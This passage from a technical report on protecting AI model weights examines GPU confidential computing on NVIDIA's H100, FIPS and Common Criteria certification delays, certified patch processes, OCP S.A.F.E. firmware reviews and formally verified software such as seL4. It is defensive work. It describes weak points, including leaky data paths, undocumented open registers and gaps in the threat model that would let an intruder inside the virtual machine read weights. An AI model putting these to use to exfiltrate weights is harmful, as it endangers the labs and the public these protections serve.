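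Corsec's announcement does not give the module's boundary or firmware version. Buyers need both, and can find them in the security policy NIST publishes with each certificate. The boundary shows whether the testers examined the whole card or only the encryption circuits. A site can rely on the certificate only if it runs the validated firmware version. NVIDIA requires H100 firmware 1.8.0 or later for the GPU's protected mode, according to the release notes for one of its drivers. If NIST validated an older version, a site with that driver would have to choose between the certificate and the protected mode.

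### A shorter wait at NIST

NIST's queue seems to be moving faster. The table compares an Amazon Nitro card (which handles security functions in Amazon's cloud servers), an Intel network module and NVIDIA's Vera module. Their histories come from sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* pages.

| Module | Reached NIST | Wait before review | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nitro card | 24 May 2025 | 329 days | Final stage on 5 June 2026, after 377 days |
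| Intel network module | 7 June 2025 | 250 days | Final stage on 14 May 2026, after 341 days |
| NVIDIA Vera module | 21 August 2026 | 26 days | Still under review on 6 November 2026, after 77 days |

Other figures are consistent with this. The number of modules in process fell from 281 in February 2026 to 244 in late July. Certificate numbers also rose faster, by 47 in the 117 days to 30 November 2025, by 120 in the next 120 days, and by 227 in the 120 days after that. The second period ends at the last entry in NIST's *FIPS 140 Series Consolidated Validation Certificate* (2026) for March. The numbering may have gaps, so these increases are rough measures of output.

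The shorter wait does not guarantee a quick certificate. By 6 November, NIST had been reviewing the Vera module for 51 days, compared with 25 days for its first review of the Nitro card. Even if NIST had approved the H100 on the day it received the report, the process would have taken about 20 months. As of 28 November 2026, no NVIDIA product is visible on the list of modules under test, although one of the 226 entries is hidden. A Blackwell GPU could be in that entry or already at NIST.

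### How the H100 protects weights in use

The H100's cryptography matters for model weights because of confidential computing, a feature that should protect data on a server even from the people and software running it. NVIDIA publishes only an overview of the feature, and most of the code is closed. Gu, Valdez and colleagues reconstructed how the feature works in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026) by recording how the driver communicates with the GPU and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents and papers.

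To load weights onto an H100 without exposing them to the server's administrators, a company starts with the weights in a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the server's main processor keeps encrypted. Intel or AMD supplies this protection, and the GPU's own protection cannot work without it.

The GPU first has to start in a trustworthy state. It contains several small management processors, separate from the circuits that do the calculations. One of them, the Foundation Security Processor, first runs code that NVIDIA fixed in the chip at the factory. It checks NVIDIA's signature on a small loader program before running it. The loader then checks and starts a much larger program, the resource manager, which runs on a second management processor and controls the GPU. *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, in the Linux kernel documentation,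 describes the same sequence, which the driver starts with a single message.

The GPU and the driver in the virtual machine then agree on a master secret and derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic. The GPU also closes most of its control registers, the addresses through which a server normally inspects and configures it. When Gu and colleagues read all 4.2 million register positions, about 8% returned a value in normal mode, but only 1,042 did in protected mode. NVIDIA does not document those 1,042 registers, so the researchers could not establish what they do and asked the company to explain why they need to stay open.

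Before releasing the weights, the virtual machine requests an attestation, a signed report of the firmware the GPU is running. Its 64 entries contain digital fingerprints of the firmware and settings, which the virtual machine compares with reference values from NVIDIA. A match is good evidence that the GPU is genuine and runs firmware that NVIDIA released, but that firmware could still have flaws.

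Finally, the virtual machine encrypts the weights and puts them in a shared area of memory. The GPU reads them from there and decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory. They stay unencrypted while the model runs because the GPU has to calculate with the decrypted values.

Gu and colleagues found six paths for data between the virtual machine and the GPU. They confirmed leaks or gaps in the protection on three of them, which affected the control information around commands but not the encrypted contents. They also found lower-risk weaknesses on two others, and reported all of these problems to NVIDIA. They could not assess the sixth path, which NVIDIA's CUDA software uses, because the code is closed. That path matters most here because AI programs normally use CUDA to copy weights to the GPU.

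Confidential computing also assumes a weaker attacker than SL5 does. Its threat model excludes attackers who open the chip package to read the memory or internal wiring, though a state laboratory might be able to do this to a stolen or borrowed GPU that was still running. It treats everything inside the virtual machine as trusted, so an intruder who takes over the AI program there can read the weights without breaking any encryption.

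### The layers outside the cryptography

A FIPS certificate is evidence about encryption and key handling. Keeping the weights secret also depends on the software that controls what gets encrypted, who may use the GPU and where the data goes next.

| Layer | What it does | Source code |
|---|---|---|
| Boot firmware | Starts the GPU and its management processors | Closed |
| GPU management processors | Control memory, keys and attestation | Closed |
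| Kernel driver | Connects the operating system to the GPU | Open |
| CUDA libraries | Let AI programs run calculations on the GPU | Mostly closed |
| GPU interconnect and its management software | Move data between GPUs and configure the links | Mostly closed |
| Network cards | Move data between servers | Firmware closed, Linux drivers open |
| Server management controllers | Let staff restart, configure and update servers remotely | Depends on the manufacturer |
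| Scheduler and containers | Assign jobs to machines and package the programs | Mostly open |

The firmware of the GPU's main management processor usually comes with the driver, so installing a new driver often changes code on the GPU too. This makes the two hard to certify separately. Nobody outside NVIDIA can count the firmware's lines of code, but its interface gives some idea of its size. Gu and colleagues identified 1,588 types of command that the driver can send to it.

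It is not even clear which processor inside the GPU handles attestation. NVIDIA assigned it to the Foundation Security Processor in a talk, but to another processor, SEC2, in its patents. Gu and colleagues suspect that NVIDIA has been moving functions from one to the other. They note that the difference has little effect on security, since both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip. It would still matter to an examiner, who has to know which code to read.

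NVIDIA's *Version 550.144.03(Linux)/553.62(Windows)*, the release notes for one driver, shows why sites keep updating. One fix addresses repeated timeouts that crashed the management firmware. Another prevents errors on machines with a particular firmware version, and a third makes concurrent operations safe on a shared H100. These are reliability fixes, but a site that refused them to keep a certified version would remain exposed to the crashes.

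An update to one layer may also force updates to others, which come from different companies. For the protected mode, NVIDIA's release notes set minimum versions for the GPU's firmware, the server's operating-system kernel, the virtual machine's operating system and the tool that verifies attestations. On Intel servers, the kernel must be a special version from the vendor.

The analysis must include the interconnect and network cards, because large models do not fit on one GPU. The H100s in the study have 80 gigabytes of memory each, so a model with two terabytes of weights needs at least 25 of them. Servers commonly hold eight, so the weights would occupy four servers and the model's data would cross the network constantly. Gu and colleagues could test only one GPU at a time, because their machine did not support the protected mode across several. Their results therefore do not cover the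 multi-GPU setup that a frontier model needs.

There are many network cards, and some are computers themselves. One server design on NVIDIA's published list of certified systems has two main processors, eight GPUs and nine network adapters. This certification is NVIDIA's own and is unrelated to any government scheme. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs built this way would contain 1,250 servers and 11,250 network adapters, all with firmware that someone has to keep up to date.

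Every server also has a management controller, a small separate computer that runs even when the server is off. An intruder who controls it may be able to interfere with the GPU's settings, so Gu and colleagues treat it as hostile. Some manufacturers submit these controllers for FIPS validation, but they face delays like the H100's. Hewlett Packard Enterprise's iLO 7 controller entered the list of modules under test in June 2025 and was still there on 28 November 2026. Its successor, iLO 8, had joined the list that October.

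The top layer consists of the scheduler, which decides which machines run each job, and the container software, which keeps jobs on the same machine apart. Both need wide privileges. In September 2024 NVIDIA fixed a flaw in its container software that could have let a malicious container reach the files of the server running it. Confidential computing should protect the weights from an intruder who exploits such a flaw, if the company uses it for every job and every GPU. Where the company does not use it, the security of the weights also depends on the scheduler and container software.

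### A hypothetical EAL6 evaluation

Suppose NVIDIA asked a laboratory to evaluate the stack at EAL6 for a single claim, that software outside a confidential virtual machine cannot read the weights loaded on that machine's GPUs.

NVIDIA could limit the target of evaluation to the GPU. The evaluators would then assume that the main processor, the driver and the virtual machine work correctly, so the certificate would leave out much of what the claim depends on. Including them in the target would require evidence from Intel or AMD, the operating system supplier and Microchip, which makes an external security chip that some of these systems use to check the GPU's first firmware. The companies would all have to agree to a joint evaluation and give the laboratory their secrets, which is commercially difficult but not impossible.

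**Specification.** If an engineer took one working day to write and check a semi-formal description of each of the 1,588 commands, that interface alone would take one person about seven years, or a team of seven about a year. CUDA, the open registers and the main processor's interfaces would add more work, but NVIDIA could afford all of it.

The mathematical model of the security rules might be one of the easier parts, because the rules are short and could be stated precisely. According to Gu and colleagues, a calculating circuit that has used protected memory can no longer access unprotected memory, and the circuits that copy data out of the protected region encrypt it.

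**Design and source code.** Vendors routinely show evaluators their code under a confidentiality agreement, so closed source is less of an obstacle to a laboratory than to the public. NVIDIA would also have to map all of its code to a semi-formal design. For code that has grown over many product generations, engineers would have to write much of that design after the code was written, and they would probably find parts of the code that nobody can fully explain.

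**Minimal complexity.** The evaluation would most likely stop here. NVIDIA added confidential computing on top of older components so that customers would not have to change their programs. Gu and colleagues found that the paths between the virtual machine and the GPU use different mechanisms, data formats and unit sizes, and concluded that this makes the security harder to reason about. An evaluator could hardly call the result minimally complex. To pass, NVIDIA would have to redesign the security functions, probably with a single path for all data, and give up some compatibility or speed.

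**Testing.** If NVIDIA redesigned them, its engineers would have to consider command order in their tests. With 1,588 commands, there are about 2.5 million ways to send one command after a different one. At one test a second, an automated system could test them all in 29 days, but sequences of three different commands would take about 127 years. EAL6 does not require testing every sequence, so the laboratory would have to choose which to test, and a flaw that needs an unusual sequence could go undetected.

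**Vulnerability analysis.** The evaluators would have plenty of published research to start from. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen papers since 2022 on flaws in the AMD and Intel technology that protects the virtual machine, and fixing such flaws can require updates to the processors' own code. Gu and colleagues also found weaknesses in the GPU's data paths without access to most of the source code, so a laboratory that had the code would probably find others. NVIDIA would have to change the product to fix each serious weakness, and the laboratory would then have to repeat part of its work.

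NVIDIA could avoid the requirement for simplicity by choosing EAL4, but the laboratory would then assume a far weaker attacker than SL5 does.

### Drivers released during the evaluation

Even a product that met every requirement would keep changing while the laboratory evaluated it. The two virtual machines in the study by Gu and colleagues ran CUDA 12.4, released in March 2024, and CUDA 12.8, released in January 2025. NVIDIA also released versions 12.5 and 12.6 in between, making three new versions in about ten months, each with a newer driver.

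NVIDIA also releases corrections between these versions. The table shows how many drivers NVIDIA would release during an evaluation if it kept to the CUDA pace, and how many it would release at two assumed intervals that allow for corrections.

| Pace of releases | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| New CUDA versions, at the 2024 pace | 3 or 4 | 7 | 10 or 11 |
| One driver every eight weeks | 6 | 13 | 19 |
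| One driver every four weeks | 13 | 26 | 39 |

A repeat evaluation of Fox's simple data diode took at least eight months, and the first evaluation of the INTEGRITY-178B kernel took at least three years, so two years would be optimistic for a GPU. At one driver release every eight weeks, the certified version would be 13 releases old after a two-year evaluation. The same pace would have produced 15 drivers during the H100's 29 months in the FIPS process.

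The table counts only drivers. The main processor, the operating system, the network cards and the management controllers have their own release schedules, and a change to any of them could take the site outside the evaluated configuration. If five suppliers each released one relevant update every eight weeks, on different days, the site would receive one every 11 days on average.

Updating less often would help. Many updates add features or speed, and a site that valued security more could skip them. It would still need the security fixes, which would probably arrive several times during a two-year evaluation.

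### Parts that could pass

A few parts of the H100 are small and self-contained enough to resemble the security chips that have reached EAL6.

The **root of trust** is the code and circuitry that run first and check the signature on the next program. Its first instructions are fixed in the chip, so no later release can change them. Because any flaw in them is also permanent, there is good reason to pay for a deep examination before manufacture.

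The root of trust starts the **boot loader**, a small program that sets aside memory, copies the resource manager into it, checks the signature and hands over control. NVIDIA can update the loader, but its task should rarely need to change. If the loader had 5,000 lines, the cost would be $5 million by Heiser's rule of thumb of $1,000 per line, which is little for a company that sells so many GPUs.

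A **key-handling block** would hold the GPU's permanent identity key, sign attestations and derive each session's keys. In the H100, only SEC2 can access the identity key, which NVIDIA burns into the chip during manufacture. SEC2 also decrypts incoming data, wipes memory and checks commands, so NVIDIA would have to separate the key functions from these tasks to keep the evaluation small.

Other chip makers submit such parts separately for FIPS validation. atsec's list includes a Level 1 certificate from October 2025 for the security coprocessor in AMD's "Turin" server processors, as well as Apple's key store and several Rambus blocks. NVIDIA may be starting to do the same. The name of its new module, "Vera PSC Cryptographic Module", suggests a security block within the processor, whereas NIST listed the H100 under the name of the whole GPU. These validations are far less demanding than EAL6,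 but they show that vendors can draw a boundary around such a block.

NVIDIA would have to keep the parts stable across generations, or every new GPU would bring the same cost and delay. Its record so far is mixed. On the H100, the Foundation Security Processor starts the main management processor, but SEC2 appears able to do this from Blackwell onwards, according to Gu and colleagues' reading of the driver code. A certificate for the H100's arrangement might therefore have been out of date by the next generation.

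If NVIDIA certified all three parts, a site would have strong evidence that its GPUs start only NVIDIA-signed firmware and that their attestations are accurate. The site could then tell exactly which version of the resource manager was running on each of its 10,000 GPUs, but an attacker who had found a flaw in that version could still exploit that flaw to read the weights.

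## How certificates and firmware reviews handle updates

Attestation can show a site exactly which firmware its GPUs are running, but the site also needs to know whether an independent reviewer has examined that version. Users of certified products, such as the imaginary R40 router, can face a choice between installing an uncertified patch and keeping a known flaw. Certification bodies ease this choice by extending certificates to changed products and, more recently, by certifying the process a vendor uses to make patches. Large data-centre companies instead use a lighter kind of firmware review that produces no certificate.

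### Drift after certification

A certificate can stop applying when the vendor changes the product or the owner's staff change its settings. Patel observes that vendors have to patch at a pace set by attackers, while certification schemes approve changes more slowly.

The staff may never have set up the certified configuration. Vendors often put the instructions for it in a separate supplement, and an administrator can run a certified product for years without learning that the supplement exists. Even an administrator who follows it may lose a setting at the first reboot if the instructions omit the step that saves it. Nobody is responsible for noticing later changes, such as the old protocol switched back on in the R40 example, because buyers usually check certificates only when they buy.

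Patel's account draws on public documents and one evaluator's work at one American laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and it gives no rates. But even a low rate would matter in a large cluster. If staff accidentally changed a relevant setting on one server in a thousand each week, about 65 servers a year in a cluster of 1,250 would no longer match the certified configuration.

Patel thinks the most valuable remedy is a command that reports whether a product is still in its certified configuration. Some vendors already supply tools that check this. GPU attestation partly performs this check, because the signed report covers settings as well as firmware. It can show that a machine no longer matches its certified configuration, but it does not certify the new version.

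### Minor and major changes

A vendor that changes a certified product can use assurance continuity to keep its certificate. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) sets the minimum rules for countries that recognise one another's certificates. The vendor tests the changed product, updates its evidence and writes an impact analysis, which lists every change and its effect on assurance. The national scheme that issued the certificate then decides whether the changes are minor or major.

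If the changes to a certified product are minor, the certification scheme adds the new version to the certificate's public listing and publishes a short maintenance report. A laboratory gets involved only if the vendor has also changed how or where it develops the product. If the changes are major, a laboratory re-evaluates the product, reusing earlier results where they still hold, and the scheme issues a new certificate.

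Maintenance establishes only that the changes did not weaken the product. It does not cover attacks discovered since the original evaluation, so a version added to a listing in 2026 may have been assessed only against attacks known in 2022, when the product was originally evaluated. A vendor that wants newer attacks considered has to request a re-evaluation or, for an unchanged product, a "re-assessment", in which the laboratory repeats the vulnerability analysis.

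No fixed rule separates minor changes from major ones, but the Joint Interpretation Library's *Assurance Continuity* (2017) gives worked examples for smart cards and similar chips.

| Change | Usual classification |
|---|---|
| Correcting a bug in a function unrelated to security | Minor, if the analysis finds no side effects |
| Moving code within the same memory | Minor, if the analysis finds no side effects |
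| Moving a cryptographic library to a different memory, with the source code unchanged | Major |
| Changing how software reads or writes memory at a low level | Major |
| Changing the key length in a cryptographic library | Major |
| Making the same chip in a different factory | Major |
| Changing a boot loader that remains usable after delivery | Major, unless the loader resists physical attack and a laboratory's code review finds no security impact |

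Some of the rules for updates are strict. Moving production to a new factory can change how much information a chip leaks through its power use or emissions, so the laboratory has to measure the leakage again even though the design is the same. By the same standards, many GPU driver releases would probably count as major changes, because managing memory is one of a driver's main functions.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) defines a major change as one that may adversely affect the assurance behind a certificate, and it lists resolving an exploitable vulnerability as one example. Several minor changes can also add up to a major one. The patch a site most needs is therefore likely to require re-evaluation, while a cosmetic update can go through maintenance.

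There are few public figures for how long maintenance and re-evaluation take. Maintenance should be fairly quick when no laboratory is involved. The closest guide for re-evaluation is Fox's data diode, which spent at least eight months in its repeat evaluation despite having no software. If a vendor issued a driver every four weeks, even a three-month re-evaluation would finish about three releases late.

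### Certifying the patch process

The European Union's Common Criteria scheme (EUCC), which has applied since February 2025, gives vendors a way to ship some patches before a laboratory has reviewed them. The European Commission (2025) allows a vendor to submit its patch process for assessment along with the product. The laboratory checks that the update mechanism works as the vendor claims and that the boundary of the target of evaluation keeps changes elsewhere in the product from affecting the certified part.

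After certification, the vendor may apply patches made under this process, and it has five working days to take the follow-up step.

| Patch | What the vendor does within five working days | What happens to the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Affects only functions outside the target of evaluation | Reports it to the certification body | Nothing changes |
| Makes a minor change of a kind agreed in advance | Submits it to the laboratory for review | The certification body acts on a new version of the certificate |
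| Fixes a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects | Submits it for re-evaluation, and may deploy it in the meantime | The certification body starts work on the changed product |

Suppose the maker of the R40 had a certified patch process. The maker could fix the traffic-analysis feature, which lies outside the evaluation boundary, and would only have to report the patch. If a flaw in the encryption library let attackers take over the router, the maker could ship the fix the same day and send it to the laboratory that week. But if a flaw let attackers delete a few log entries, the certification body might not consider the effects critical. A fix that involved a major change would then need the ordinary review, so customers could wait longer for it than for the fix to a worse flaw.

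The five-day deadline applies only to the vendor. The scheme's patch rules set no deadline for the laboratory, so a site could run an unreviewed patch for months, relying on the vendor's process. Relying on that process is a weak defense against an SL5 attacker, who might break into the vendor's build system and insert malicious code before the vendor signs the patch. ENISA (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, notes in a draft advisory that recent incidents show build systems and update delivery are attractive targets.

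ISO/IEC TS 9569 (ISO, 2023), a related international specification, has the same limit. It adds patch-management requirements to a Common Criteria evaluation, but they apply to the original product and do not include any tests of the patched one. The evaluation can provide useful evidence that a vendor makes patches carefully, but it does not show that a particular patch is safe.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) tried the idea in practice before either set of rules took effect. In June 2021 it certified the genugate 10.0 firewall at EAL4+, including its patch management. The firewall's maker, genua, reports in *Unique Worldwide* (2021) that it had the update software tested for vulnerabilities, that a laboratory evaluated the process for creating patches, and that the BSI checked the cryptography. The company expected later versions to need less work to certify, and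 described the product as the only one in the world with certified patch management at the time.

Public examples above EAL4 are hard to find. *EUCC Certification Report* (Mujal, 2025) describes an evaluation of an NXP security chip platform at EAL4+, with the vulnerability analysis used at EAL6 and EAL7. The platform can install NXP-authorised updates to its operating system and cryptographic library, but NXP did not provide an assurance continuity policy for keeping the certificate current.

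Guidance is also at an early stage. ENISA's *EUCC Certification Scheme* lists a guideline on minor and major changes, published in December 2025, but none on patch management. The Swedish company Combitech (2026) added the ISO specification to its certification procedures' recommended sources in the same month. A vendor seeking a certified patch process at EAL6 would therefore have few precedents to follow.

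For a GPU, the benefit would depend on what the vendor included in the target of evaluation. If the target contained only the root of trust, the vendor could report almost every driver release without affecting the certificate, but the certificate would provide no evidence about the drivers. If the target also included the resource manager, the certificate would cover much more of what protects the weights, but a laboratory would need to review many releases.

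### How a S.A.F.E. review works

The Open Compute Project (OCP) is an industry group that develops shared designs for data-centre hardware. In 2023 it introduced the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) with help from Microsoft and Google. According to a Microsoft blog post, *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Bryankel, 2023), data-centre companies were already hiring outside experts to audit their suppliers' firmware. But each company usually kept the results to itself, so suppliers faced overlapping demands and smaller customers learned nothing from the audits.

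Under S.A.F.E., a hardware vendor hires an approved reviewer. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) explains the process from the perspective of NCC Group, which sells these reviews. The reviewer starts with a threat model, which describes who might attack the device and how. The vendor supplies design documents, circuit diagrams and access to its engineers. The reviewer then examines the firmware in up to three scopes, each of which builds on the one before.

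In a **Scope 1** review, reviewers look for flaws that could compromise a single component. They may read the source code that handles commands and communications, and check how the firmware uses cryptography.

**Scope 2** adds the interactions between components. In one device, NCC Group found unclear trust boundaries between the main system and a newly developed protected area, so one could be used to attack the other. Testing each requirement separately could easily miss a fault like this.

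**Scope 3** adds physical attacks. NCC Group's reviewers recently tried to make a device's main chip skip its start-up firmware checks by disturbing the chip, and showed in a short time that such attacks were plausible. IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026) suggests this scope for roots of trust, security processors and stored long-term secrets. Ideally, the reviewers would also read the code that defines the chip's circuits.

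The reviewer gives the vendor a confidential report, the vendor fixes what it can, and the reviewer tests the fixes. If the vendor asks, the reviewer also produces a short, digitally signed report that identifies the firmware by its hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The vendor must publish this short report to claim S.A.F.E. endorsement, even if some issues remain open. The reviewer can refuse to issue the short report if they did not get enough information.

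The review does not pass or fail a device, although marketing can give that impression. The Open Compute Project lists reviewed devices as "approved" and supplies logos for them, and AMI, which makes server firmware, announced that it had achieved "certification". Buyers need to read the short report to learn what the reviewer covered and which problems remain.

When the vendor releases a new version, it gives the reviewer the changes to the design, documentation and source code. The reviewer concentrates on the additions and checks whether they create gaps in the threat model.

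Because the signed reports include firmware hashes, a large cluster's software could compare them with the hashes in a GPU's attestation before releasing weights to it, and refuse any firmware that nobody had reviewed. A GPU that received an emergency patch the previous day would have no matching report, so the site would still have to decide whether to trust the patch or wait. According to Bryankel, Intel planned to demonstrate a link between attestation and short reports in October 2023.

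### Which firmware has been through it

Several vendors of data-centre components have announced reports.

| Product | Type of component | Report |
|---|---|---|
| AMD Instinct MI300X | GPU | Prototype of a published short report, announced October 2023 |
| SK hynix PE9010 | Storage drive | Short report, announced October 2023 |
| AMI Aptio Community Edition | Firmware that starts a server | Short report, October 2024 |
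| AMI MegaRAC Community Edition | Firmware for a server management controller | Short report, December 2024 |

The first two reports come from Bryankel and the others from AMI. None covers a network card. The management-controller report is particularly relevant to AI sites, but it covers only one edition of AMI's firmware, not the customised versions that server manufacturers may install.

Kondziela and colleagues do not say how long a review takes. Reviewing the differences between two versions should be much faster than a Common Criteria re-evaluation, because the reviewer does not have to complete a standard set of evidence or wait for a government scheme. But without published start and finish dates, outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers could keep up with a GPU vendor that releases a driver every few weeks.

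### Compared with EAL6

S.A.F.E. gives up a good deal of assurance in exchange for this flexibility.

| | EAL6 | S.A.F.E. |
|---|---|---|
| Design evidence | Mathematical model of security rules and a semi-formal design | Threat model and the vendor's technical documents |
| Required simplicity | Minimally complex internals | None |
| Development sites | Evaluators check that security measures are sufficient | No site audit in the process NCC Group describes |
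| Assumed attacker | High attack potential | Depends on the threat model and scopes |
| Final judgement | A national scheme reviews the laboratory's verdict | The reviewer reports findings without a verdict |
| New version | Maintenance or re-evaluation | Review of the differences |

The lack of a site audit matters because a state could tamper with firmware at the developer's premises. Bryankel writes that short reports cover the code's origin and whether the vendor follows secure development practices, but this is weaker evidence than a visit by evaluators.

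The vendor chooses and pays the examiner under both regimes, but S.A.F.E. has no government body to check the examiner's work. The vendor also controls publication, so if a GPU has no report, a buyer cannot tell whether the vendor never ordered a review or withheld an unfavorable one.

Repeated reviews of small changes can also let errors accumulate. If a vendor made 13 releases a year and each review had a 2% chance of missing a serious new flaw, the chance of missing at least one that year would be about 23%. The 2% is invented, and a full evaluation can miss flaws too. It would still make sense to repeat the whole review from time to time, especially since a small change may interact badly with code that a reviewer last read years earlier.

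In return, S.A.F.E. can cover firmware that could never be simple enough for EAL6, such as the GPU's resource manager, because an experienced reviewer can still read its source code and attack it. ROCA and EUCLEAK showed that evaluators can miss a serious flaw even with formal evidence and government oversight. For large, changing firmware, a recent expert review is probably more useful than an EAL6 certificate for a version no longer in use.

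### More flaws and hurried fixes

The need for quick reviews is growing. ENISA expects AI-assisted tools such as Anthropic's Mythos to increase the number of vulnerabilities that manufacturers have to assess and patch. Some will be in the parts of a GPU on which other protections depend. In a May bulletin on its graphics products, AMD (2026) described a flaw in its security processor's operating system that could let a malicious trusted program read and change the system's core memory. It also described poor isolation of the GPU's hardware registers. A site that held model weights could not safely leave flaws like these in place while it waited a year for a certificate.

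More patches would also strain S.A.F.E., because its reviews depend on scarce experts. If five suppliers each released an update every eight weeks, a site would receive about 33 a year. A team that needed two weeks for each review could complete only 26, so the site would fall behind even without an increase in patches.

Installing an update everywhere at once also carries risks. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a defective update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. No attacker was involved. Operators of an AI site therefore have reason to try even an urgent fix on a few servers first, although the rest of the cluster remains exposed to the flaw it repairs until the trial ends.

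## Machine-checked proofs that can be rerun when code changes

Too few expert reviewers exist to re-examine every release of a GPU's firmware, but a computer can recheck a mathematical proof about the firmware whenever the vendor changes it. In formal verification, people or AI systems write a proof that a program or circuit meets a precise specification, and a small program called a proof checker confirms every step. If a code change breaks the proof, the checker stops at the step that no longer holds, and someone has to repair the proof or the code.

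### A proof about two programs

Suppose a computer has 200 memory cells, numbered 0 to 199. Program A owns cells 0 to 99 and program B owns cells 100 to 199. To store a value, a program gives the kernel a position within its own area.

The specification is that no store request from A can change a cell that B owns. The implementation is a few lines of kernel code that reject any position outside 0 to 99. If the position is valid, the code adds it to the number of the program's first cell (0 for A, 100 for B) and stores the value in the resulting cell.

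The proof has two cases. If A gives a position outside the range, the kernel stores nothing, so B's cells don't change. If A gives a position within the range, the kernel adds 0 and writes to a cell between 0 and 99, none of which B owns. Since no single request from A can change B's cells, no series of requests can either.

Suppose a programmer mistakenly lets the kernel accept positions from 0 to 100. Testers who never tried position 100 would miss the error, but the second case of the proof would fail because A could write to B's first cell. The proof would also fail if an engineer later gave each program 120 cells and forgot to move the start of B's area.

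The specification covers only writing, a gap that would matter for model weights. If the kernel let A read any cell, A could copy all of B's memory and the theorem would still be true. The checker would not detect this gap, because it only checks the proof against the specification as written. A better specification would add that nothing A can observe depends on B's cells.

EAL7 requires formal evidence for a specification and a high-level design, but not for the running code. For the INTEGRITY-178B kernel, reviewers compared the mathematical model with the source code by hand, so a person would have to repeat the comparison after each change. Machine-checked proofs can extend to the source code, and sometimes to the compiled program.

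### seL4: 7,500 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof

The seL4 kernel, first verified in 2009, isolates programs from each other much as INTEGRITY-178B does. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed it, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C, but not the assembly or the 1,200 lines of C that start the kernel.

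The seL4 proof was 200,000 lines long in Isabelle, a program for writing and checking proofs. People wrote 165,000 of those lines and software generated the rest, according to *benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025), which corrects several common claims about seL4. That is 22 handwritten lines of proof for each line of verified code.

The whole seL4 project took about 25 person-years, including design, programming and the development of new tools. About 12 of those went into proving the kernel. At the rate of that proof, verifying 10 million lines of drivers and firmware would take 16,000 person-years. The seL4 researchers have put the cost of this kind of verified software at $200 to $400 per line, well below Heiser's figure of $1,000 per line for EAL6+.

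The 2009 proof showed that the C code meets its specification for every possible input. The researchers later proved that a correctly configured kernel prevents programs from changing or reading each other's data without permission. For some processors, they also proved that the compiled program matches the C code.

All of these results rest on assumptions. For the 2009 proof, Lin lists the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code, the processor and its caches. The later work on compiled programs removed the need to trust the compiler, but not the hardware. The proofs also do not cover how long operations take, so one program might still learn something about another by measuring delays.

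The team has kept the proof current since 2009. It has had few bugs to fix in the verified code, so most changes have been new features, faster code or support for other processors. Rechecking an unchanged proof takes only computer time, but repairing a broken one can take a lot of work. In one early case, a change to less than 5% of the code took about a person-year to re-verify, because it broke rules about access rights that much of the proof relied on. The developers find it hard to predict how much work a change will need, and they expect customers who want a new verified feature to help pay for it.

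### A verified component in Amazon's cloud

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has since put a verified component into a large commercial product. The component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, is part of a hypervisor, the software that divides a server among customers' virtual machines. AWS announced the engine in December 2025 and released it on all servers with its Graviton5 processors in June 2026, according to InfoQ (2026).

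AWS verified only the hypervisor's isolation engine. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* explains that only this engine can reach a virtual machine's memory, processor registers and devices. The rest of the hypervisor has to send it requests through a small set of commands. If the proof's assumptions hold, a bug elsewhere in the hypervisor might crash a customer's virtual machine but could not expose its data.

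According to AWS's technical announcement, *Nitro Isolation Engine*, the engine controls the tables that translate each virtual machine's memory addresses into real locations. These tables have the same role as the first-cell numbers in the example of A and B. If none of one machine's tables leads to another machine's memory, the first machine has no address for that memory.

AWS designed the engine for verification from the start. Its engineers wrote it in a restricted form of the programming language Rust, leaving out advanced features that would have complicated the proofs, according to an Amazon description quoted in *EC2's formally verified "isolation engine" provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* (Shkotin, 2026). They proved that the engine keeps each machine's data confidential and unaltered, follows its specification, and has no runtime or memory errors. The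 models and proofs total about 260,000 lines according to the announcement, and 330,000 according to slides from AWS (2026). The engineers proved each module separately before combining the results, which should limit how much of the proof they have to repair when the code changes.

The proofs cover the commands for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine, and AWS intends to extend them to the engine's other major security components. They assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware work correctly. AWS also plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. Until it does, customers have to rely on the company's own account of what it has proved.

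Graviton5 is a general-purpose processor, so the proofs do not cover the firmware or memory inside a GPU. AWS also had advantages that the owner of an AI cluster usually lacks. It designs the processor and the hypervisor itself, and it could move the security-critical work into a small new component.

### HighVoltage: proving code already in use

Most AI sites have to protect software that nobody designed for verification. HighVoltage, a 2026 project by the software company Galois and the AI company Math, Inc., tests whether AI can help verify such software. RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology conceived and funded the project. It targets about 1,200 lines of Linux kernel code that carry out the WireGuard handshake, in which two machines confirm each other's identity and agree on encryption keys.

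WireGuard's *Formal Verification* describes earlier proofs that the handshake's design keeps the keys secret. Those proofs cover the sequence of messages, but the code that implements it can still contain mistakes. HighVoltage aims to prove that the code in use follows the design and makes no memory errors.

According to Galois' *High Voltage*, Galois and Math, Inc. are attempting the same task with different tools. Galois is using a mature toolchain for verifying C code in the proof assistant Rocq. Math, Inc. is using Lean, a newer proof assistant with less developed tools for C code, and expects to improve those tools as it works. If neither company succeeds, they plan to document exactly where the tools or the AI fell short.

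Verifying 1,200 lines at seL4's rate would take about two person-years. The partners hope to finish in days or weeks, but Galois gives no deadline and had published no result by August 2026. Success would be useful to AI sites, which could use WireGuard to encrypt traffic between servers.

### How far AI has cut the cost

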